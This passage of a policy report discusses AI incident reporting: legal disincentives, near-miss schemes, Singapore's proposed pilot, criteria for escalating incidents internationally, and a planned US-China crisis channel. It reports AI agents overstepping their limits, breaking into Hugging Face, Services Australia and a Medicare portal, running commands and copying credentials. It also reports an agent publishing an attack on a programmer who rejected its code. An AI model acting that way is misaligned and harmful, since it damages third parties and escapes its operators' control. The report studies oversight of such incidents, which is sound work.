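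After an incident, developers would have to plan a fix, and someone would check that they carried it out and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others can already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though it is unclear how much they use it.

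Kara's remaining recommendation is to try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. The seven recommendations don't include a duty to warn the country where the harm happened, so an American state could adopt all of them and a foreign government might still learn of the harm from the news.

### Why companies stay quiet

A company that writes an honest account of a failure may create evidence against itself. To win damages under tort law, which covers most civil claims for injury, a plaintiff has to prove harm, and an incident report can help do that. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He expects courts to treat AI systems as products too. Companies that understand their failures best therefore have the most reason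 not to document them.

Wei and Heim found that people and companies in other industries also commonly cite legal uncertainty and liability as reasons for not reporting incidents. Some firms deliberately keep fewer records in case a court later asks for them. This is worse than not reporting, because it leaves later investigators with less evidence.

Reputation and competition also discourage reporting. A developer that reports ten incidents can look more dangerous than a rival that reports none, even if the rival isn't looking for them. AI developers have also been reluctant to disclose how they train their models, and outsiders often need that information to explain a failure.

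Governments can have their own reasons not to ask for incident reports. Regulators may fear that a rise in reports will make them look ineffective. McGregor adds that it is politically hard to collect data that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits, so he advises governments to start with AI security incidents, since they have decades of practice in security. That would be easier, but officials would have to define "security" carefully. Wei and Heim use the word for attacks on an AI system and would call harm done by the system a safety incident, but the staff of a hacked website would consider a break-in by an AI agent a security incident. A programme that used a narrow definition could leave out the Hugging Face breach.

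### What makes people report

Legal penalties work to some extent. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% under these laws, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies in those states kept quiet even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's requirement that someone be injured could have a similar effect to the encryption exemption, because a developer can lawfully say nothing about a serious loss of control that happened to injure nobody.

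Protecting people who report near misses seems to work better than penalties. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The best-known example of such protection is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which they have less reason to fear because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish aviation workers, has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions.

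Near misses are worth the effort of reporting because they are much more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI incidents are at all similar, a government that receives reports only of deaths and disasters will miss most of the available warnings.

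American railways copied the aviation system, and NASA runs their version too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. So confidentiality and a trusted operator aren't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers may behave more like the railways. Developers compete fiercely, they have almost no labour unions to help run a scheme, and their products are used across many industries with different regulators.

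Protecting companies that report incidents also conflicts with punishing them. Companies won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it, but broad immunity would let a careless developer escape the consequences by reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes combining safe harbours for participants with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Wei and Heim note that systems which try to serve both learning and accountability are rare, and that governments may need separate ones. For AI, a sensible division would be to require reports of serious harm to a regulator and have a different body run a confidential channel for near misses.

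### Cost, over-reporting and leaks

The objection about cost is strongest where several agencies ask for the same information. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. An AI company that operates in fifty countries could face similar overlap. A common form would help, and large developers could manage it. Small companies and hospitals that merely use AI would find it harder, so they need a shorter form. Wei and Heim did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

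Over-reporting could be a bigger problem for AI than it was for hospitals, because software can flag events without anyone deciding they matter. Suppose one run in a million includes a blocked attempt to enter a forbidden system. Each billion runs would then produce 1,000 near misses, and OpenAI reviewed billions of runs after the Hugging Face hack. A small office could not investigate them all, but it could ask companies to report every case in which an agent got past a control, along with monthly counts of failed attempts. The counts would leave out some detail but would still show a sudden rise.

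A vague definition doesn't solve this, because companies can exploit it. When US car safety officials asked manufacturers for documents about defects, some manufacturers denied that the problems were safety-related. One later recalled cars for the same faults officials had identified.

The risk of leaks is the hardest of these objections to answer. A criminal could learn from a report how an agent broke into a server and do it again, particularly if other servers have the same flaw. The report is more likely to leak as more governments receive it, and some of those governments run hacking operations of their own. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption doesn't protect them from spies. This risk is a good reason to leave technical details out of the first notice, but not to delay it, since a notice such as "one of our agents entered your statistics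 portal in June" is of little use to an attacker.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

By the autumn of 2026, governments outside the United States and the EU were clearly interested in AI incident reporting. On 21 September, leaders including Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint appeal posted on the Finnish president's website. Among other things, it urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that, at a closed meeting during a Singapore cybersecurity conference in October, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when AI systems carry out cyberattacks.

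On 28 October, Wong made a more specific proposal at an online meeting that Finland and Norway hosted for leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he noted that what people know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, although governments and businesses also use the models. "As users, we ourselves encounter serious failures or near misses," he said. Many of these fall outside existing reporting rules.

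EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) summarises remarks that Wong's Office has published. In the proposed pilot, interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what a report should contain. They would then explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and find out what works before considering a wider system. Joining would be voluntary, and exchanges would respect legitimate security and commercial secrets.

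Including users is the most valuable part of the idea. A hospital that notices a model giving dangerous advice could report it without waiting for the developer to agree there is a problem, and a second hospital abroad could check for the same fault. Both would be more likely to report if they knew the information couldn't be used against them in court, so the participants would need to agree on this protection early.

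Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia was using the agent that broke into its systems. A pilot that took reports only from developers and users would exclude victims of other people's agents, who may have the first evidence of a cross-border breach. Participants could easily include these victims at the start, when choosing their categories. The other main risk, illustrated by the railway scheme, is that too few organisations join for the reports to show anything.

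Finland and Norway said that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say that governments had accepted the pilot or would launch it. On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed a declaration calling for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Finland and Norway, but not Singapore, among the signatories that day.

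## Deciding when an incident needs an international response

A government that receives an incident report must decide whether to handle it alone or involve other countries. The reporting laws offer little guidance on this because they mostly cover what companies must tell regulators. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for the decision and tries them on ten incidents.

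### The eight criteria

Assessors apply the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means the incident needs no international response.

1. Was AI a cause? Assessors record high, medium or low confidence. They discard the incident if they are fairly sure that AI played no part, but keep it provisionally if they can't tell.
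2. Is the system in scope? The authors propose no exclusions of their own, but they follow those in existing law, such as the AI Act's exclusion of military systems.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? A model may have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone may have stolen a dangerous model's files, with no confirmation that the theft is contained. Or the developer may be unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. Any of these means escalating at once.
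4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a cause with other recent incidents, assessors treat them as one and add up the harm.
5. How severe is the harm? Assessors check whether it falls into one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or damage to democratic norms. They then score it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and escalate if any category reaches 4.
6. Does the response need international coordination? Assessors escalate if they have confirmed harm in two or more countries. They also escalate if harm is still spreading across borders and either another country must act to contain it or the harm is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
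7. Has an incident that is no longer spreading done permanent damage that affects other countries? If so, they escalate.
8. Was it a near miss? If the harm would have reached level 4 or 5, and the same failure could happen in other developers' systems or in other countries, they issue an alert. They discard everything else.

The period for grouping incidents under criterion 4 depends on what they share. It is about 30 days for incidents with the same technical cause, such as a shared model or dataset, and 60 days for those with a similar use or group of users, such as companion chatbots. It is 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models, because reports from several companies take longer to accumulate. A developer can find incidents that share one of its own components, but only an organisation with reports from many developers could reliably find the other two kinds.

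To judge how much damage is permanent, assessors consider four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring what society has lost, such as trust in institutions. At each stage they estimate *D*, the share of the change that no one can reverse, from 0 to 1. Nobody knows *D* on the first day, so they start with the worst case that fits the evidence and revise it later. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in 1974 that keeping one's options open has a value of its own when damage may be permanent and its effects are uncertain.

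In their flowchart, Gomez and colleagues treat level 4 severity as enough to escalate an incident, but elsewhere they also require the harm to spread across borders. The stricter rule seems better, because a country may need no foreign help with a fatal software fault in one of its own hospitals.

### Acting before anyone confirms harm

The three emergencies in criterion 3 work like the short list of diseases that governments must always report to the WHO. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify escalating before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single person or organisation can see both the danger and the harm.

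A stolen model meets all three. The developer may detect the theft, but it can't see who gets hurt once the thief runs the model on other computers. If the law requires a report only after an injury, as California's does, the developer may never learn that it has to report the theft. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

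The list is deliberately narrow, since every addition would bring more false alarms. It excludes election deepfakes. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified either, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agent if anyone had been monitoring it.

### Ten test cases

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity level 4 |
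| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual deepfakes of real people | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Heavy chatbot use was associated with psychosis, suicidal thoughts and deaths | Escalate | Combined harm across borders, some of it irreversible |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated widely |
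| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI did not tell police about the violent chats of a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalate | Combined severity of 4 to 5 |
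| A related network filled websites with propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity of 4 to 5 |

The Moltbook incident shows why near misses need their own category. Security researchers got into the company's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents that could make payments. The company secured the database within hours, so little harm resulted. If criminals had used the tokens to move money, the incident would have called for escalation.

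The ricin case is less convincing. Assessors would have escalated it at once if there had been proof that a chatbot had helped make the poison. Nobody outside the investigation knew whether one had, and the paper's rule is that a case should stay open when AI's role is unclear. The paper raises the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status, which seems necessary. Without it, an assessor could close a case about a weapon because the chat records hadn't arrived.

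Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and no government has used the framework. Two of the cases overlap, since the propaganda network was part of the Russian campaign. Nearly all of the incidents were already well known and serious, so the test can't show how many trivial ones would set off false alarms. Some results are also explained inconsistently. One account says the Chinese-linked hacking triggered immediate escalation, but the detailed results say that none of the three emergencies had occurred and that the case was decided on severity. The outcome was the same, but officials who don't know the framework would probably disagree more often. Gomez and colleagues recommend trying the framework in exercises with governments, developers and the public.

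### What the military exclusion means for autonomous weapons

The Gaza case was probably the most severe of the ten. Reports alleged that people reviewed 37,000 targets for about 20 seconds each, which the Israeli military disputes. The harm was estimated at level 5, but the case was discarded at criterion 2 because existing rules exclude military uses.

Assessors would also exclude incidents involving autonomous weapons. If an army lost control of a swarm of drones that was hunting people, they would discard the case before they reached the question about loss of control, regardless of the number of deaths.

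Under a proposed "refer out" route, assessors would pass severe military cases to someone else. The proposal leaves open whether assessors should at least record these cases, which would help investigators see patterns across conflicts. Referral would achieve less because there is no standing international investigator for autonomous weapons.

### Four reasons why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues attribute missed incidents to four features of current rules, including the requirement for confirmed harm, which applies even when the developer can see only the danger.

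Another problem is that the rules score each incident separately. One fake sexual image may score level 2 or 3, but Grok's users were making about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Grouping related incidents helps, though the proposed periods for doing so can expire too soon. Intelligence analysts and journalists linked the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, and most had left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. The criteria also group incidents by their technology or use, so a shared attacker isn't enough to connect them.

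Some legal thresholds are also impractical to test, such as the AI Act's category for breaches of fundamental-rights law. To apply it quickly, a developer would need a list of the relevant laws, a view of what counts as breaching each one, and a sign of a breach that it could find in its own data.

The last problem is that rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, while some harms are continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, and there is no particular day when anyone would file a report.

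To solve these problems, officials need better thresholds, agreed definitions of harm, and someone who holds the data and is willing to share it.

### Fifty casualties or a three-hour outage

*California SB 53* (2025) sets clear thresholds for catastrophe, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but a wide range of harms falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

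The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms, uses several lower thresholds. According to European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of these conditions:

- It affects more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them. Similar limits apply to transactions and business partners.
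- It lasts more than 24 hours, or an important service is down for more than two.
- It has an impact in two or more EU countries.
- It compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business or its ability to comply with the law.
- It costs more than €100,000.
- It damages the firm's reputation, for example through media coverage.

A three-hour failure of card payments in two countries would therefore count as a major incident, even if nobody lost money. A malicious break-in that could lead to data loss counts even if it meets no second condition. Firms must also check every month for repeated small incidents. Two or more within six months count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause and together meet the test.

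DORA's approach seems better for AI, because several modest signs together can trigger a report before anyone dies. It needs some changes, though, because a developer often can't count the people its model harmed the way a bank can count its clients. DORA's rule on break-ins also covers only malicious ones. Nobody directed the Medicare agent to attack anything, so governments that copied the wording could miss another breach like that one.

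DORA also has a useful test for whether an incident concerns another member state, which is whether the incident's root cause lies there or it has had a significant impact there. A similar test for AI would bring in both the country where an agent was running and the country where it did damage. Neither DORA nor California's law sets out when governments should respond jointly, so an international threshold could reasonably be higher than DORA's.

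### Watching for an abnormal change

Harm from a popular chatbot is always present in many countries. A rule that escalated whenever such harm existed would be triggered constantly, while a rule that never escalated it would let it get worse without anyone noticing.

Banks can't eliminate fraud, so they track their usual losses and react when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for continuous AI harms. Suppose that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users normally show signs of a mental health crisis. Officials would not investigate that usual rate, but they would investigate if it rose above an agreed tolerance, such as 0.10% for two weeks running. On OpenAI's figures, a rise to 0.10% would mean about 200,000 more people each week.

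Before anyone could set sensible tolerances, developers would have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", such as conversations that may distort a user's view of reality. Anthropic found severe forms in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions. Developers would then need to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.

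The approach could also catch gradual harm from medical software, if hospitals compared misdiagnosis rates across countries. But it treats the starting level as normal, however bad that level is. A slow rise can also escape notice if officials keep updating the baseline. Developers currently choose their own baselines and have an interest in choosing generous ones.

### A faked recording two days before a vote

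Suppose that 48 hours before polls open, an anonymous account posts a recording in which a candidate seems to offer money for votes. Someone in another country made it with a voice-cloning tool.

| Criterion | Hour 2 | Hour 12 | Day 3, after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Unknown | Probably, according to forensic analysts | Yes, the tool's maker finds it in its records |
| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
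| 3. Emergency? | No | No | No |
| 4. Pattern? | Unknown | The same accounts posted two earlier fakes, but the tool is unknown | Yes, one tool made all three within 30 days |
| 5. Severity | Unknown | Level 3 | Level 4 if the result was close, otherwise lower |
| 6. Coordination needed? | Unknown, because nobody knows the source | Yes, a channel run from abroad keeps reposting it | No, it has stopped spreading |
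| 7. Permanent damage abroad? | Unknown | Not reached | No, if the margin was wide |
| 8. Near miss? | Unknown | Not reached | Yes, if the margin was wide |
| Outcome | Depends on how officials treat unknowns | Escalate | Escalate if close, alert if not |

At hour 2, officials who answer "no" wherever they lack evidence will discard the case. If they instead assume the worst because an election is hard to rerun, they will escalate it, but they would also escalate a genuine recording. An alert seems the best choice because it lets officials ask for help without declaring the recording fake. Gomez and colleagues treat a lack of information or capacity in the affected country as grounds for an alert.

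By hour 12 there is a strong case for escalating and 36 hours remain before the vote, although nobody knows who made the recording or how many voters believe it. By day 3 officials know much more, but escalating can no longer help those voters. Officials may never learn how many votes the recording changed, so even a "level 4" rating would be partly a guess.

Criterion 6 could also cover too many incidents. In many countries, the people who can remove a post work for a platform based abroad, so almost any widely shared fake could require action in another country. Assessors would need an extra condition, such as evidence that the platform's local office can't or won't act.

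### Who should decide

Gomez and colleagues offer their criteria as an aid to "legitimate decision-makers" but do not say who these should be. Developers usually see the first signs of danger but, as Gomez and colleagues note, have the least incentive to report them.

The affected country has the strongest claim to make this decision because it can see the harm and has the most reason to act quickly. But it may lack the evidence, and its government may be dishonest. A government that is losing an election could call a damaging but genuine recording a foreign deepfake, then ask other governments to press platforms to remove it.

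The developer's home government can demand records and order the company to act, but it may also want to protect an important industry or hide what its own intelligence services are doing. Other governments cannot independently check the developer's records, whereas they can measure a radioactive release themselves.

An international body could be more neutral, but nobody has the power to declare an AI emergency the way the WHO Director-General can declare a health emergency, and governments wary of the WHO would probably resist creating that power. Within the EU, a network of cyber crisis officials called EU-CyCLONe becomes active when an incident overwhelms one member or significantly affects two or more. That works among countries with shared laws and courts, which rival powers don't have.

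A workable compromise would be to let either country issue an alert without the other's consent. If a country asks for an escalation, independent experts could check the answers within a day and publish their confidence in each. That country would have to hand over the original file or logs, which would make a false claim riskier.

Governments should also make this decision without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues leave out the attacker's intent because officials can rarely establish it in time, and because countries must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent could also let a government ask for help with a recording without accusing a rival of making it. In election cases, the request should come from the electoral commission, because ministers are often candidates. This safeguard is weaker where the government controls the commission.

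## Warning other governments about AI incidents

Officials who decide to warn another government about an incident must reach the right person there, possibly at night, and convince that person that the message is genuine. A crisis channel, often called a hotline, is a standing line between governments for urgent messages like these. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, and much of the debate about how such channels should work concerns theirs.

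### What a working channel needs

The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried text rather than speech, which leaves less room for translation mistakes and gives leaders time to think. Operators tested it every hour. Governments can copy much of this for AI, though they will need people with different skills at each end.

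Each government would have to name staff who are on duty day and night and who know enough about AI to tell a stolen model from a malfunctioning one. Those staff must also be able to reach someone at the AI companies at any hour, because the companies hold most of the records. The existing lines between Washington and Beijing don't suit this work. Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice to set up a call on their telephone link, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

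A fixed message format saves time and reduces misunderstanding. It might have separate lines for what happened, when, which model and computer systems were involved, whether the event is still going on, what the sender has done about it, and what the sender wants. Staff should be free to write "unknown" on most lines, much as governments can when they report a nuclear accident. Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS suggest building the template from existing schemes such as the OECD's common format for incident reports.

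The recipient also has to know who sent the warning. Software can clone a minister's voice, and fake diplomatic conversations already circulate. According to Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026), the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service blamed Russia for a fake transcript of a call between Andy Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Governments could digitally sign their warnings. Officials could exchange the public keys in person and agree on a phone number to use if the signature system fails.

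The threshold for sending a message is an AI incident, which Karson and Koh define as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and which endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. Neither the Medicare breach nor a faked recording of a candidate on the eve of a vote would qualify. A threshold this high keeps the line clear for emergencies, but staff might go years without using it. Karson and Koh therefore want the two sides to exchange technical information routinely between emergencies. Those exchanges seem a good place for cases like the Medicare breach, which were alarming but not disastrous.

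Both sides also need to agree how soon the recipient must reply, because silence is hard to interpret. American officials called Beijing on the leaders' hotline after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Nobody answered either call. If the recipient had to acknowledge a message within an hour and send a first answer within a day, the sender could at least tell a slow investigation from a refusal to talk.

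Finally, staff have to practise so that they find problems before a real incident. A drill may reveal that a phone number is out of date, or that the officer on the night shift has no authority to pass a message to the army.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The idea goes back to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Karson and Koh, China's foreign ministry announced afterwards a dialogue on AI between the two governments. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected talks on it to start within four to eight weeks.

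China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent concentrated on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Each government then published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American summary.

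| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel | Both sides agree to establish one for AI incidents | Both sides agreed to establish one for SI incidents |

The U.S. and Chinese texts match closely, which is encouraging, but the only operational commitment in either is to create a channel. Their different terms for AI could also cause confusion. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" (SI), and the White House says both leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" normally means systems far more capable than humans. A Chinese officer who understood "SI incident" in that sense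 might expect something much rarer and more frightening than a security lapse at a chatbot company.

Bessent gave a few more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and to set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. China's summary didn't mention model testing. EconoTimes adds that each government would tell the other about incidents involving its own models. That wording makes sense for an experimental agent that escapes from an American laboratory, but less so when criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack hospitals, since Beijing may know no more about the attack than anyone else.

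The speech did not supply the details on staffing, thresholds and follow-up that were missing from the public record. The September texts also omit the message format, authentication, reply times and drills. Some of these details may exist but be unpublished. Governments have good reason to keep authentication procedures secret, but little reason to hide the name of the responsible office or the general kinds of incidents they would report.

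It is unconfirmed whether the November dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a larger agreement, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the Chinese account doesn't support its claim.

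It is unclear what would count as the "next exchange". The Korea Times thought it probably meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, it has happened, though the leaders also had to discuss tariffs, Taiwan, Iran and soybeans or another crop that Trump wanted China to buy. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) instead describes an AI-specific dialogue, which suggests a separate meeting of officials. It is also unconfirmed whether anyone can yet send an alert through the channel. The leaders' next chance to settle the details was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet again.

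### Failures that look like attacks

The main argument for a channel is that it could stop one government from mistaking another's technical failure for an attack. Suppose an American company's agent, trying to finish a harmless research task, gets into the network of a Chinese electricity company. Staff there see an intruder run commands and copy credentials, as OpenAI's agent did at Services Australia. On a power network, this would look like preparation for sabotage. Chinese officials might respond by breaking into American networks, which the Americans would see as an unprovoked attack.

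A message from Washington could interrupt this if it contained facts the Chinese could check. It might list the internet addresses the agent used, the servers it entered, and the time the company stopped it. Engineers in China could compare the list with their own logs and see whether the activity ended at that time. A government that was really spying would be reluctant to send such a list, because doing so would end its access. The list would be much stronger evidence than a diplomat's assurance, though it wouldn't prove innocence, since a spy might give up one break-in to protect another.

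In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a submarine. Officers brought President Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had given Russia accurate notice of the launch beforehand, but nobody in Moscow had passed it on to the radar operators.

The government sending the warning could have the same problem, because it may not know what its companies' agents have done. Until OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, the US government could not have warned Australia about it, however good the channel between them. Karson and Koh accept that neither the United States nor China has a well-developed system for collecting incident reports at home, but think they should start building the channel anyway because that will take time too. That seems right,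 as long as the victim can use the channel to ask questions. In the example of the electricity company, Chinese staff would probably notice the intruder before the American company did. They could send the addresses to Washington and ask whether anyone recognised them.

Sceptics doubt that either government would use the channel when it mattered. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 are good evidence for this, as is China's decision in 2022 to cancel several military dialogues and leave the defence telephone link dormant over US House speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In each case Beijing seems to have treated communication as a favour it could withdraw to show anger, which would make the channel least reliable when the danger of misunderstanding is greatest. Karson and Koh also mention the American worry that China would demand concessions in return for taking part. They expect this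 to be less of a problem if both governments fear AI accidents about equally, and they see some movement towards that, for example in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Deception is a harder problem. Once governments accept "our agent did it by accident" as an explanation, any hacking agency could use it to excuse a deliberate attack. A state could also send false alerts to learn how quickly the other side reacts, or ask about an intrusion to find out whether its own hackers have been noticed. Even an honest question reveals what the sender can detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this.

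The channel can still be useful despite these problems. Governments can already lie to each other through embassies, and a hotline doesn't oblige them to believe the messages they receive. The risk is that officials relax because a message has arrived. They should treat it as a claim to check, and the message format should require enough detail to check it. Without that detail, the sceptics are probably right to doubt the channel's usefulness.

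### Who should run it, and for which incidents

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to host the channel because military contacts are often among the first that governments cut off during a dispute. In the United States, the State Department could lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main technical contact with AI developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Each pair would combine diplomats who know how to word a message with specialists who can understand it.

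Keeping the military out doesn't guarantee that a call will be answered. The calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 were on a line between US and Chinese political leaders. And if an incident looks like an attack, the military will be preparing the response. The US centre that exchanges notices about nuclear weapons with Russia has a director from the State Department and a serving officer as deputy. A civilian AI desk could also have a military deputy, or at least have orders to pass urgent messages to the military within minutes. The US and Chinese armed forces are also negotiating their own agreement on crisis communication.

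Economic officials, rather than diplomats or soldiers, have so far done this work. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and China's commerce ministry treats the September dialogue as part of the trade talks. This probably helped the two sides agree, since these officials meet often and have other things to bargain over. But tying an emergency line to trade talks is a poor long-term arrangement. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. If the talks collapse, the people responsible for AI alerts may stop speaking to each other for reasons unrelated to AI.

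There is also a dispute about whether the channel should cover attacks. Karson and Koh would restrict it to risks that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, thefts by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists. They would handle clearly hostile state acts elsewhere and keep arguments about blame out of the channel. These limits would make the channel easier to agree on and harder to turn into another place for accusations.

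In the first hours of an incident, people often can't tell an accident from an attack. If staff have to rule out hostility before they send a message, they will stay silent in the cases the channel is meant for. A better rule would let either side report or ask about any serious event whose cause is unknown, and move the matter to another channel once there is good evidence that a state did it on purpose. Washington and Moscow used their hotline in roughly this way in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the US ship Liberty, President Johnson told the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were on their way to the ship, so that nobody would think they were joining the war in the Middle East. That message could be useful before anyone agreed on who was to blame for the attack.

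### Two countries or many

A channel between two countries is easier to build than one among many because it involves fewer languages, fewer secrets to protect and fewer governments that can block a decision. Karson and Koh also argue that the United States and China lead in advanced AI, so a channel between them covers the developers of most of the models that could cause a large incident.

A US-China hotline would not cover most of the possible victims. Australia is a close American ally, but it would not be part of it. If a Chinese AI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government would have depended on Washington to pass on the news. Smaller countries with weaker ties to Washington or Beijing would be in a worse position. They use the same models and are less able to notice when something goes wrong.

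China says it wants a wider system. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson calls the UN the main channel for governing AI and the talks with Washington one important pathway. Trump has little interest in global arrangements. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit he opposed international rules that he thought could constrain AI. An alert network need not regulate anyone, but the dispute over the WHO's amended health rules suggests that governments may mistake it for regulation, or treat it as regulation when that suits them.

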